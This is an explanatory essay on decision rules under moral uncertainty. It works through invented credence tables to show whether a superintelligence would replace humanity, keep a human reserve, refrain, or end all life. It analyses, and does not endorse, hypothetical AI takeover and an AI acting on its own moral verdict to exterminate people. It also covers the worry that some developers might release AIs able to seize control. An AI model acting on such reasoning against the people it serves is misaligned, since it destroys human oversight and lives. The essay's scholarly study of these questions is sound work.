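# Decision rules under moral uncertainty and whether a superintelligence would spare humanity

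## What is the choice, and why would the AI's moral uncertainty matter?

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is true, as opposed to being unsure about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate it in *Moral Uncertainty* with Alice, who has £20 to spend. She knows the money could buy either four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years, or a pleasant dinner for herself. But she doesn't know how much she owes to strangers far away, so even though she knows every relevant fact, she can't tell whether she must give the money or may eat out.

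Catholic theologians fought over a version of this problem in the seventeenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts. Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits would permit an act if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, often in connection with abortion, and have given it much more sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

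A superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, could face the same problem with far more at stake. Suppose it wants to do what is right and has the power to remake everything within its reach. If it were certain of one moral theory, it would act on that theory, and humanity's survival would depend on what the theory recommends. If it were uncertain, humanity's survival would also depend on how it chooses an act when moral theories conflict.

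All of this assumes that moral reasons would influence what the AI does, which philosophers dispute. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that nobody can program a complex goal in full detail, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goals by making them cohere with one another and with its makers' goals. He thinks this comes close to ethical reasoning, and puts the chance that superintelligences will be ethical automatically at about 30 percent. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to two philosophers who expect intelligence to bring ethical insight. He argues that this would happen only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions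 hold.

Builders could also deliberately give an AI the moral motive, and then it would matter less whether intelligence alone would produce it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already states such an aim in a document called Claude's constitution. The company wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including in situations of moral uncertainty and disagreement.

### Bostrom's morally right AI and the Milky Way

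The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more direct version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered building an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right, a proposal he called "moral rightness". He reasoned that humans understand right and wrong imperfectly, and perhaps understand the concept of moral rightness even less well, whereas a superintelligence might understand both better. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), which quotes the passage, traces the underlying idea that rightness is independent of our fallible nature back to Plato.

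The builders of such an AI would specify its target as "what is right" and leave it to work out what that is, so they would not have to write down a moral theory themselves. In *Superintelligence 24*, an installment of an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace (2015) classes this as a form of "indirect normativity". She compares it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI would do what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be. Aiming at moral rightness avoids some complications of that scheme. By her summary, it is also the better of the two if moral realism is true (if some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks), though it "may be terrible for us".

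If moral realism is false, the AI is searching for something that doesn't exist, so the plan needs a fallback. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, suggests instructing the AI to shut down in that case, or to carry out some other default that people have judged harmless. He is inclined to think that no objective morality exists. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* objects to Bostrom's framing of the issue, arguing that ethics can be objective without moral realism.

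Bostrom's main worry, though, is that there is a moral truth and the AI finds it and acts on it. Suppose that truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure and make as much of it as possible. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. The AI might instead turn the accessible universe into computing hardware and run computations that are themselves pleasurable experiences. Bostrom calls matter used this way "hedonium". Copying existing people into the computers wouldn't help them much, because simulating a human brain is also an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Although the AI would have made no mistake and would bear no malice, Bostrom concludes that "a likely consequence is that we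 all die."

Bostrom was reluctant to accept the sacrifice and proposed a compromise. The AI would convert almost everything but set aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure, so the loss of pleasure would be about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom conceded that anyone who prefers the preserve does not always put acting permissibly first, but he held that the preference was still "consistent with placing great weight on morality", which Häggström disputes.

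In this scenario, the moral truth is already known, and the preserve is wrong by that standard. People choose it anyway, for their own sake, when they decide what to build. A morally uncertain AI could have its own moral reason to leave humans a galaxy, if it found hedonistic utilitarianism quite plausible but also took seriously the idea that killing everyone would be a terrible wrong. By utilitarian standards, leaving humans the galaxy would sacrifice almost nothing. One commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group made roughly this point, giving as one reason to keep the galaxy that we might still be morally uncertain after the AI had thought about the matter at length.

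Moral uncertainty is not good for humanity in itself. An AI certain that it must never kill an innocent person would be safer for us than one that merely finds the prohibition plausible. Uncertainty helps in the case Bostrom feared, where the AI's leading theory recommends replacing us, but only if the AI lets the other theories influence its decision.

### What the AI has to work with

Most of the vocabulary philosophers use for this goes back to the set-up in *Moral Uncertainty*. An agent must choose one of several options. It has a credence in each of several moral theories, which is the probability it assigns to that theory being true. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as numbers between zero and one without insisting that anyone's are that precise. They leave open whether the credences that count are the ones the agent actually has or the ones it ought to have on its evidence.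 The difference matters somewhat in practice for an AI, because people who want to predict what it will do need to know its actual credences, which could be poorly supported by its evidence.

It is plausible that a superintelligence would be morally uncertain, at least for a while, but nobody has shown that it must be. The book gives three reasons why people should divide their credence among moral views, and some apply to an AI better than others. First, ethics is hard, because a verdict depends on weighing many subtle considerations and an error in one of them can overturn the whole view. That seems true for any reasoner, though a better one would make fewer errors. Second, intelligent and well-read people disagree about many moral questions, and some of them may have evidence that others lack, such as different experiences or intuitions. An AI that learns about morality from human intuitions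 and arguments would inherit this conflicting evidence. Third, people are overconfident. In psychological studies, people who say they are 98 percent certain of something are wrong about 30 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence about a machine with different habits of judgment.

MacAskill and colleagues make an exception for moral claims that almost everyone accepts, such as the claim that it is wrong, other things being equal, to kill an innocent adult. High confidence in that claim seems reasonable, but it gives humanity little protection because it applies only when other things are equal. Hedonistic utilitarians can agree that killing is nearly always wrong, since it nearly always reduces happiness. They disagree with everyone else in the rare case where killing would bring an enormous gain, and a superintelligence that could use the resources of the cosmos would be in that situation.

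Each theory rates the options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to that theory. The term is broader than "goodness", since a theory of rights may give a low score to an act with good results because the act wrongs its victim.

A decision rule, which philosophers call a metanormative theory, is a procedure for getting from credences and scores to a choice. Some rules use only the theory with the highest credence. Others allow hedging, which means letting theories the agent thinks less likely also influence the choice.

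The case for hedging relies on an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard example is a medical one by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would almost cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. If a full cure has a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has a certain value of 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

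Setting aside a galaxy for humans looks a lot like choosing drug A. It is nearly as good as full conversion according to utilitarianism, and nowhere near as bad as a massacre according to theories that forbid killing. Whether moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about drugs is itself contested.

Moral uncertainty is easy to confuse with uncertainty about facts. An AI that was certain of hedonistic utilitarianism could still be unsure of a fact, such as how much pleasure and suffering a typical life contains. Häggström points out that if every sentient life contained more suffering than pleasure, the theory would recommend ending all of them. The AI would be morally uncertain if it were unsure whether the balance of pleasure and suffering is what matters.

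### Four options and four theories

Decision rules are easier to compare using a concrete case, so the invented one below shows how they can lead to different choices. The credences are also invented, not taken from a survey of philosophers, and the scores are round figures that fit the general character of each theory. The AI has four options.

- Replace: humans die, and all matter goes to happy digital minds.
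- Reserve: the same, except for a region that the AI keeps for humans.
- Refrain: the AI leaves humans and the cosmos alone.
- End life: the AI painlessly ends all sentient life.

Humans survive under Reserve and Refrain and die under the other two options. The AI knows exactly what each option would bring about, so all its uncertainty is moral. MacAskill and colleagues generally make the same simplification. The AI divides its credence among four theories, and under each theory the options score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

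| Theory | Credence | Replace | Reserve | Refrain | End life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare view | 40% | 1 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rights view | 30% | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Person-affecting view | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused view | 10% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1 |

The total welfare view, of which hedonistic utilitarianism is one version, ranks options by the sum of everyone's well-being, no matter whose it is. It ranks Replace first because digital minds could probably get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives several reasons. Software can be copied quickly. A digital mind needs no food or housing, and if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, to use the paper's illustration, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.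 Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Their designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures over time. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" of this sort as an objection to utilitarianism, because the theory seems to require everyone else to make way for them.

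Reserve gives up a small part of this, here a thousandth. That is a generous allowance for humans, since Bostrom's figure of one galaxy in a hundred billion would put the score at about 0.99999999999. Refrain scores 0.01 because human lives have some value on this view, but much less than the lives the same matter could support. End life scores 0 because it leaves no well-being.

On the rights view, each person has a claim against being killed that no amount of benefit to others can override. Replace and End life both score 0 because they kill everyone, even though the killing under End life is painless. Refrain wrongs nobody. Reserve also kills nobody, but it loses a tenth of a point because the AI takes nearly the whole universe without asking the people who might have had some claim to it.

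According to the person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only to the extent that it is better or worse for particular people who already exist or will exist whatever the agent does. Creating a happy person doesn't count as a benefit, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. Trillions of happy digital minds therefore don't count in favor of Replace, while the deaths of existing humans count heavily against it. Reserve beats Refrain, assuming people would live somewhat better in a region that a superintelligence looks after than they would coping with disease and disaster alone. This ranking also assumes that no digital minds exist yet when the AI chooses. If some did, their interests would count too, and Shulman and Bostrom note that existing digital minds could gain a great deal from more hardware, which would let them run faster and experience more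 in the same time.

The suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. End life comes first because nobody would ever suffer again. Refrain is close behind, at 0.9, because suffering would stay at roughly its present scale. Replace comes last, even though the digital minds are happy, because it fills the universe with minds, and even a tiny share of bad experiences among so many would add up to far more suffering than Earth has ever held. Reserve scores only 0.001 because it differs from Replace by just one region. On a view like this, suffering matters just as much when it is far away. Another commenter in the reading group saw this difficulty for Bostrom's compromise, remarking that some moral systems "can't coexist, even in different galaxies".

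The theory with the most credence ranks replacing humanity first, but theories with a combined credence of 60 percent score that option at zero. Only one theory, with a credence of 20 percent, ranks Reserve first, although theories with a combined credence of 90 percent score it at 0.9 or higher. Two reasonable-sounding decision rules applied to this table could give different answers about whether any humans should survive.

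### How much the numbers mean

Decision rules differ in how much information they need from the scores. The least demanding reading of the table is ordinal, which uses only the order of the scores. On this reading, the total welfare row ranks Replace first, followed by Reserve, Refrain and End life. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 would do just as well, as would any other numbers in the same order. The near tie between Replace and Reserve is lost.

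On an interval scale, we can compare the sizes of the gaps between a theory's scores. On the total welfare view, the gap between Replace and Reserve is 0.001 and the gap between Reserve and Refrain is 0.989, so the second gap is 989 times as large as the first. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperature, but a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. If CW is an acceptable set of scores for a theory, then so is k × CW + c, for any positive number k and any number c. Multiplying the total welfare row by 1,000 and adding 5 gives scores of 1,005, 1,004, 15 and 5. The same two gaps are now 1 and 989, so their ratio is unchanged and the scores still represent the same theory.

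Some theories don't supply even this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and those that violate it, with no claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. The rights view in the table could easily be such a theory. If so, its defenders would reject the 0.9 for Reserve as too precise.

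Comparing gaps across theories is harder still. If two cities each have a thermometer with unlabeled units, each thermometer can show how much more its city warmed on Monday than on Tuesday, but no one can tell which city warmed more. Moral theories may be in the same position. In the encyclopedia's example, a person could save five people by killing one, and she divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. She can weigh the two against each other only if there is a fact about whether four extra deaths matter more on utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition matters on the other theory. MacAskill and colleagues call theories unit-comparable when such comparisons make sense, though some philosophers think they never do.

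Scoring the options from 0 to 1 under every theory, as the table does, already answers this question. The choice of units is arbitrary within a single theory, but using the same range for all four assumes that the difference between the best and worst options is equally large on each. Lockhart proposed this principle, with an equal range for every theory in each choice, as a way to give theories an equal say. A supporter of the total welfare view may well object that the stakes on that view are vastly larger than the table implies, since the AI is deciding whether a hundred billion galaxies fill up with bliss or stay empty. Multiplying the total welfare row by a million would reflect this objection without changing anything inside the theory, but it could change what the AI does.

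Equal range also makes the scores depend on which options are available. Suppose the AI can't rebuild the cosmos, so only Refrain and End life remain. After rescaling, the gap between them grows from 0.01 to 1 in favor of Refrain on the total welfare view, and from 0.1 to 1 in favor of End life on the suffering-focused view. On the rights view it stays at 1. The theories' relative influence over this choice has shifted a lot, though neither option has changed and the AI has learned nothing new about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such shifts can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory it takes seriously.

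## What happens if the AI follows the theory it finds most likely?

The simplest decision rule, which philosophers call My Favorite Theory, is to do whatever the theory with the highest credence permits. In the example, that theory is the total welfare view, at 40 percent, so the AI chooses Replace and everyone dies. The other three theories have no influence. The AI chooses Replace even though Reserve scores only a thousandth of a point lower on the total welfare view, and it would still do so if the difference were Bostrom's one part in a hundred billion.

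Edward Gracely proposed the rule in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version in 2014. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and then trying to follow that theory. The rule is also easy to apply, since the agent needs the verdict of only one theory.

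The main attraction of following the most likely theory is that the AI never has to compare how much is at stake on different theories. Gustafsson thinks such comparisons are usually arbitrary, and gives the example of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. Suppose one unit of average well-being matters as much on the second theory as one unit of total well-being matters on the first. Making one person better off by one unit then counts for 1 on the total view and, in a population of eight billion, for one eight-billionth on the average view, so the average view would hardly ever affect the choices of an agent that weighed both. Any other exchange rate needs a justification, which neither theory provides.

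The simple version of the rule has two faults that its defenders can repair. First, theories can tie. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, imagine a man split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If the rule lets him act on either, it lets him sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman rule this out by forbidding him to act on whichever of the tied theories he violated most recently. Second, the favorite theory may allow several options, including one that a less likely theory condemns. Gustafsson and Torpman then use the next most credible theory to choose among those options.

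The second repair doesn't help humans here, because the total welfare view doesn't rank Replace and Reserve exactly equal, and under this rule even a tiny advantage prevents a tie. If it did rank them equal, the rights view would break the tie and humans would keep their region.

### How many theories does the AI have?

Suppose the AI notices that its total welfare view is really two theories, one on which well-being consists of pleasure and one on which it consists of getting what one wants. The AI gives 25 percent credence to the first and 15 percent to the second. Both rank Replace first, and the AI's credence that some total welfare theory is true is still 40 percent. But the rights view, at 30 percent, is now the most likely single theory, so the AI chooses Refrain and spares humanity, even though the distinction between the two welfare theories has nothing to do with whether it should.

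MacAskill and Ord call this the problem of theory-individuation and consider it the decisive objection to the rule. Dividing theories more or less finely can make My Favorite Theory select any of the four options, even if the total credence in each family of views stays fixed.

| How the AI counts its theories | Leading theory | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Four undivided theories | Total welfare, 40% | Replace |
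| Total welfare split into 25% and 15% | Rights, 30% | Refrain |
| Total welfare split into four equal parts, rights into two | Person-affecting, 20% | Reserve |
| Total welfare split into five equal parts, rights into four, person-affecting into three | Suffering-focused, 10% | End life |

The rule therefore needs a principle for counting theories. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the agent is certain that they will never disagree about a choice it actually faces, and as two otherwise. This removes the arbitrariness, but the test is very hard to pass, especially for a superintelligence. An AI that will go on to design billions of digital minds can hardly be certain that a theory that values pleasure and one that values desire satisfaction will never recommend different choices. It would have to count them separately, along with every variant that puts a slightly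 different weight on suffering.

MacAskill and Ord apply this rule to an ordinary agent. Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. She is 98 percent confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so her credence is split among 98 versions of prioritarianism, at 1 percent each. These versions disagree in some very rare cases, but they all favor the equal distribution here. She has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism, which favors the larger total. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, utilitarianism is her favorite theory, so she ought to choose the unequal distribution, which she is 98 percent sure is wrong.

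Gustafsson replies that the objection rests on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that is a different decision rule with its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together as a unit. If they do, there must be a non-arbitrary way of counting theories, and My Favorite Theory can adopt it. He also suggests that an arbitrary element, such as prioritarianism's exact weighting, may count against a theory, since arbitrariness is a flaw in a moral theory.

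The handicap isn't convincing, because Tracy can take that flaw into account when she sets her credences. If she is still 98 percent sure of prioritarianism, penalizing it again counts the flaw twice. As for the dilemma, MacAskill and colleagues deny that they rely on a general ban on doing what is almost certainly wrong. They couldn't accept one, because their preferred rule sometimes recommends an act that is probably wrong in order to avoid a small chance of something much worse. They rest the objection on how obvious the answer is in Tracy's case. That leaves Gustafsson's second possibility open, but even if it holds, we would know only that a good way of counting exists, and anyone who wanted to build the rule into an AI would still have to say what it is.

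Christian Tarsney has proposed a coarser way to count theories, which Gustafsson also describes. The agent groups theories whose content makes them comparable, works out what each group recommends in aggregate, and follows the most plausible group. The AI's two total welfare theories would probably fall into one group again. The suffering-focused view might join them if it measures happiness and suffering in the same units but weights them differently. This seems more sensible than counting every variant separately. However, the AI would then have to weigh the stakes of different theories within each group, so its choice would no longer depend on credence alone.

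### Choosing the option most likely to be permissible

The AI could choose the option most likely to be permissible instead of following the most likely theory. Under this rule, called My Favorite Option, the AI adds up its credence in all the theories that permit each option, then chooses the option with the highest total. How it counts theories no longer matters, so Replace gets 40 percent whether the total welfare view counts as one theory or fifty.

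My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option can easily lead to different choices. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, which permits only the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She has a combined 50 percent credence in two theories that permit the linguine with clams, one because it disregards the welfare of clams and the other because it forbids only pork. Under My Favorite Theory, she should order the pie, and under My Favorite Option, the linguine.

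My Favorite Option's recommendation to the AI depends on what the rights view permits. If every theory permits only its top-ranked option, Replace wins with 40 percent, against 30 for Refrain, 20 for Reserve and 10 for End life. But theories of rights typically prohibit certain acts and leave the agent free to choose among the rest. If the rights view permits both Refrain and Reserve because neither kills anyone, Reserve gets the rights view's 30 percent as well as the person-affecting view's 20 percent. Reserve then wins with 50 percent, and humans survive.

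So humanity's survival would depend on whether taking most of the universe without asking anyone counts as a wrong or only a drawback under the rights view. It seems odd for a question about property in distant galaxies to settle whether the AI may kill everyone. The margin is also small. If the AI had more than half of its credence in the total welfare view, Replace would win whatever the other theories implied.

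The set of available options can also change the result. Suppose again that each theory permits only its best available option, but that the AI can no longer choose Refrain or End life. The three theories other than the total welfare view all prefer Reserve to Replace, so Reserve wins by 60 percent to 40. The AI would then spare humans, whereas it would kill them if Refrain and End life were available.

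MacAskill and Ord raise a related problem: an agent that follows the rule can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. In their example, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, with the following rankings from best to worst. All three theories rank option A′ just below A.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Second | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
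| Third | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A. Someone offers her B, and she takes it because the second and third theories rank it above A. She then trades B for C, which the first and second theories rank higher, and C for A′, which the first and third theories rank higher. She now has A′ and is certain that A was better. Further rounds could take her to worse and worse options.

A superintelligence might foresee a series of trades like Ursula's and refuse to start. MacAskill and Ord answer that foresight helps in simple cases but fails in more complex ones. But by 2020, in their book with Bykvist, they defended an account that can itself produce preferences that run in a circle from one choice to the next. They argued that whether such an agent ends up with a worse series of choices is a separate question, which depends on how it plans ahead. Ursula's trades are therefore a weaker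 objection than they first seem.

### Why neither rule can hedge

MacAskill and Ord's other main objection is that both rules ignore how much is at stake. They describe an agent who has 51 percent credence in a theory on which harming someone is no worse than allowing the same harm, and 49 percent credence in a theory on which it is much worse. The agent could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. Holding back would be slightly wrong under the first theory, while going ahead would be gravely wrong under the second. Under both My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option, the agent should go ahead, because its credence in the first theory is two percentage points higher.

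Another of their cases is closer to the AI's position. Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, each patient survives with a welfare of 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare. On the first theory, splitting the drug achieves 49 out of a possible 50, and on the second it achieves 98 out of a possible 100. Splitting it seems right, yet Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong, because on either theory it would be better to give one patient the whole vial.

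Both rules require that at least one theory permit the chosen option, so Susan cannot split the drug under either. Reserve is the same kind of compromise. If the AI had no credence in the person-affecting view, and the other theories permitted only their top choices, it could not choose Reserve under either rule, however it divided its credence among those theories and however highly they scored Reserve.

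Gustafsson replies that "higher stakes" means nothing until someone says how to convert the units of one theory into the units of another. The conversion seems easy in Susan's case, because both theories measure welfare and differ only about whose welfare counts, but it is much harder in the AI's case. Saying that Reserve is slightly worse on the total welfare view and much better on the rights view already compares the two theories, and the table makes that comparison by giving both the same range. Someone who rejects every comparison of that kind can consistently dismiss the objection. But they must also accept that an AI should kill everyone for a one-in-a-hundred-billion improvement by the standards of a theory it thinks is probably false, which many people will see as a good reason to look for a way to make the comparison. Gustafsson has since rejected My Favorite Theory, though on grounds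 that require no such comparison.

### Whose credences would the AI have?

Under My Favorite Theory, a small difference in credence can change what the AI chooses. If slightly more than five percentage points moved from the total welfare view to the rights view, the rights view would become the most likely theory and the AI would choose Refrain. It therefore matters where an AI's credences come from. They could reflect the full range of human moral writing, the AI's own later reasoning, or the opinions of the fairly small group of people who train it.

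*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay AI Frontiers published on September 9, 2026, is about that group. It argues that a large fraction of the people developing AI hold or lean heavily toward total utilitarianism, and that this could lead to the replacement of humanity. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

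There is little evidence about what people in the industry believe. The only figures are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, and AI Frontiers cites no survey behind them. He estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe better off, and that another 5 percent or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Even if he is right, 10 percent is a small minority, and a person can think that AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

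Much of the rest concerns personal connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The essay describes the movement as aligned with utilitarianism. Anthropic's president is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organizations, and its chief executive once shared a house with him. The head of the company's personality alignment team was formerly married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement. These connections are weak evidence of anyone's moral credences, and MacAskill himself co-wrote the case against My Favorite Theory set out above.

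The AI Frontiers essay also draws on published work, which is better evidence of how some utilitarians think, though not of how common they are. Shulman and Bostrom considered giving 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans, and the essay treats the small human share as a sign of utilitarian priorities. But an agent that cared only about total welfare would have no reason to give humans even that much unless doing so helped to increase the total.

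AI Frontiers infers a danger from this evidence, though it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, and that they may prefer to keep something for humans. It argues that nobody controls outcomes that precisely. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of AI, utilitarians who thought this would forfeit an enormous amount of future well-being might release AIs capable of taking control, and accept some risk of extinction.

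The inference further requires the developers to act on total utilitarianism when it conflicts with their other moral beliefs, and either to take the gamble themselves or to pass the theory on to their AIs. The AIs must also be capable of well-being, or the developers must believe they are. The first requirement matters most here, because someone who finds total utilitarianism more plausible than any rival will follow it even to human extinction only under a rule like My Favorite Theory. Utilitarians needn't accept that rule. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, on the utilitarian website utilitarianism.net, criticizes it, partly because it doesn't help someone who finds different versions of utilitarianism equally plausible. It is unknown whether people at AI companies would hedge under pressure, and the essay offers no direct evidence either way.

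One commenter on the forum post observed that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" concerned about human extinction, and argued that a utilitarian could want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs might have no well-being, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future. Another pointed out that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, which needn't include anyone's well-being. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to be careful now, but they depend on uncertainty about facts, so they wouldn't protect humanity from an AI that knew digital minds could be happy and how to make them so. Some people do reason in the way that worries AI Frontiers. Another forum post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, tentatively argues that unaligned AIs aren't clearly bad from a total utilitarian perspective, because the theory is impartial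 about whether AIs share human preferences.

The AI Frontiers essay proposes that AIs follow something closer to commonsense morality, and recommends a theory that Hendrycks (2026) set out in *Eigenism*. An agent following this theory adds up everyone's well-being, weighting each individual's by how closely that individual is connected to the agent's own pattern of information. A human agent would therefore give family and other humans more weight than distant digital minds. An AI agent could instead give more weight to other AIs, which might resemble it more than we do. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critique of the paper published before the essay, argues that even for a human agent, the theory could favor replacing everyone on Earth with people more similar to the agent, possibly even if the replacements were less happy in total.

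## Does weighing credence by stakes save humanity or doom it?

An AI that hedges has to weigh how likely each theory is against how much is at stake if it is true. The simplest way is to multiply the two. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, the AI takes an option's score on each theory, multiplies it by its credence in that theory, and adds up the results. If the credences are C₁, C₂ and so on, and the scores are CW₁, CW₂ and so on, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

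EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

The AI chooses the option with the highest sum. For Reserve, the sum is 0.4 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.87. Refrain gets about 0.55, Replace 0.4 and End life 0.1. The AI therefore keeps a region for humans, although only the person-affecting view ranks that option first.

Humans would survive even if the AI were nearly convinced that it should replace them. Suppose it had credence only in the total welfare view and the rights view. Choosing Reserve over Replace loses 0.001 on the first and gains 0.9 on the second, so the AI would choose Reserve unless its credence in the total welfare view exceeded about 99.89 percent.

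### The case for the rule

MacAskill and Ord defend the rule partly with the cases that count against My Favorite Theory, such as the doctor who should split the drug. They also argue more generally that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts, for which maximizing expected value is the standard approach. Nobody thinks uncertainty about biology, history and the weather each needs its own decision theory, so they argue that it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

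One possible reason for an exception is that moral truths are necessary. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, it could not have been false, whereas a coin could land either way. MacAskill and Ord answer with a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still give each possible digit a credence of one in ten and pay up to $1 for the bet.

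They also describe Sophie, who is certain she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat. An AI that wasn't sure whether its digital minds mattered morally could easily be in the same position.

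The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that the analogy leads to odd advice about a person's own good. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows he won't enjoy the art, but he has some slight credence that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. He would lose nothing by stopping, so under the rule he should stop, but Weatherson thinks he makes no mistake by walking past. MacAskill and Ord reply that stopping would take time he could enjoy elsewhere. If Bob instead had two equally long routes home, and one passed some great architecture, taking that one would seem sensible. This seems right, and it suggests that the original case is persuasive because we still count the lost time, which Weatherson assumed away.

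Another objection is that the rule demands too much. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give away much of their income, and that failing to do so is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and Ord show that the rule doesn't require everyone with the slightest credence in his conclusion to give, because the money has other uses that could matter. They estimate that $3,400 could do as much good as saving a child's life. Most people would think it wrong to keep that money even if it bought only a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but would be much less sure at one in a hundred. So the stakes if Singer is right may be between 10 and 100 times the stakes if he is wrong. Someone with 10 percent credence in his view should then give, but someone with less than 1 percent needn't.

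The rule leads to moderate recommendations here because the stakes differ by a factor of at most about a hundred. They could differ by much more in the AI's choice.

### How the exchange rate changes the answer

The AI chose Reserve when each theory's scores ran from 0 to 1. If it multiplies one theory's scores by a constant and leaves the others unchanged, its choice changes as follows.

| Theory scaled up | Multiplier | Choice |
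|---|---|---|
| Total welfare view | Above about 1,175 | Replace |
| Rights view | Above about 11.5 | Refrain |
| Person-affecting view | Any above 1 | Reserve |
| Suffering-focused view | About 4.5 to 46 | Refrain |
| Suffering-focused view | Above about 46 | End life |

Swamping can therefore either save humanity or doom it. Scaling up the rights view leads a superintelligence to protect humans, while scaling up the suffering-focused view leads it first to protect them and then to kill them.

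Anyone who programs this rule into a machine has to choose an exchange rate between moral theories, whether or not they realize it. In *Accounting for Context* (2026), a robot chooses between two rooms. The example assumes that utilitarianism scores the left room 1, a theory of duties scores the right room 3, and all other scores are 0. The robot's credences vary with the room it is assessing, so it multiplies the 1 by 0.2 and the 3 by 0.4. The right room gets 1.2 and the left gets 0.2, so the robot chooses the right room. If the utilitarian score for the left room had been 7, the robot would have chosen that room instead.

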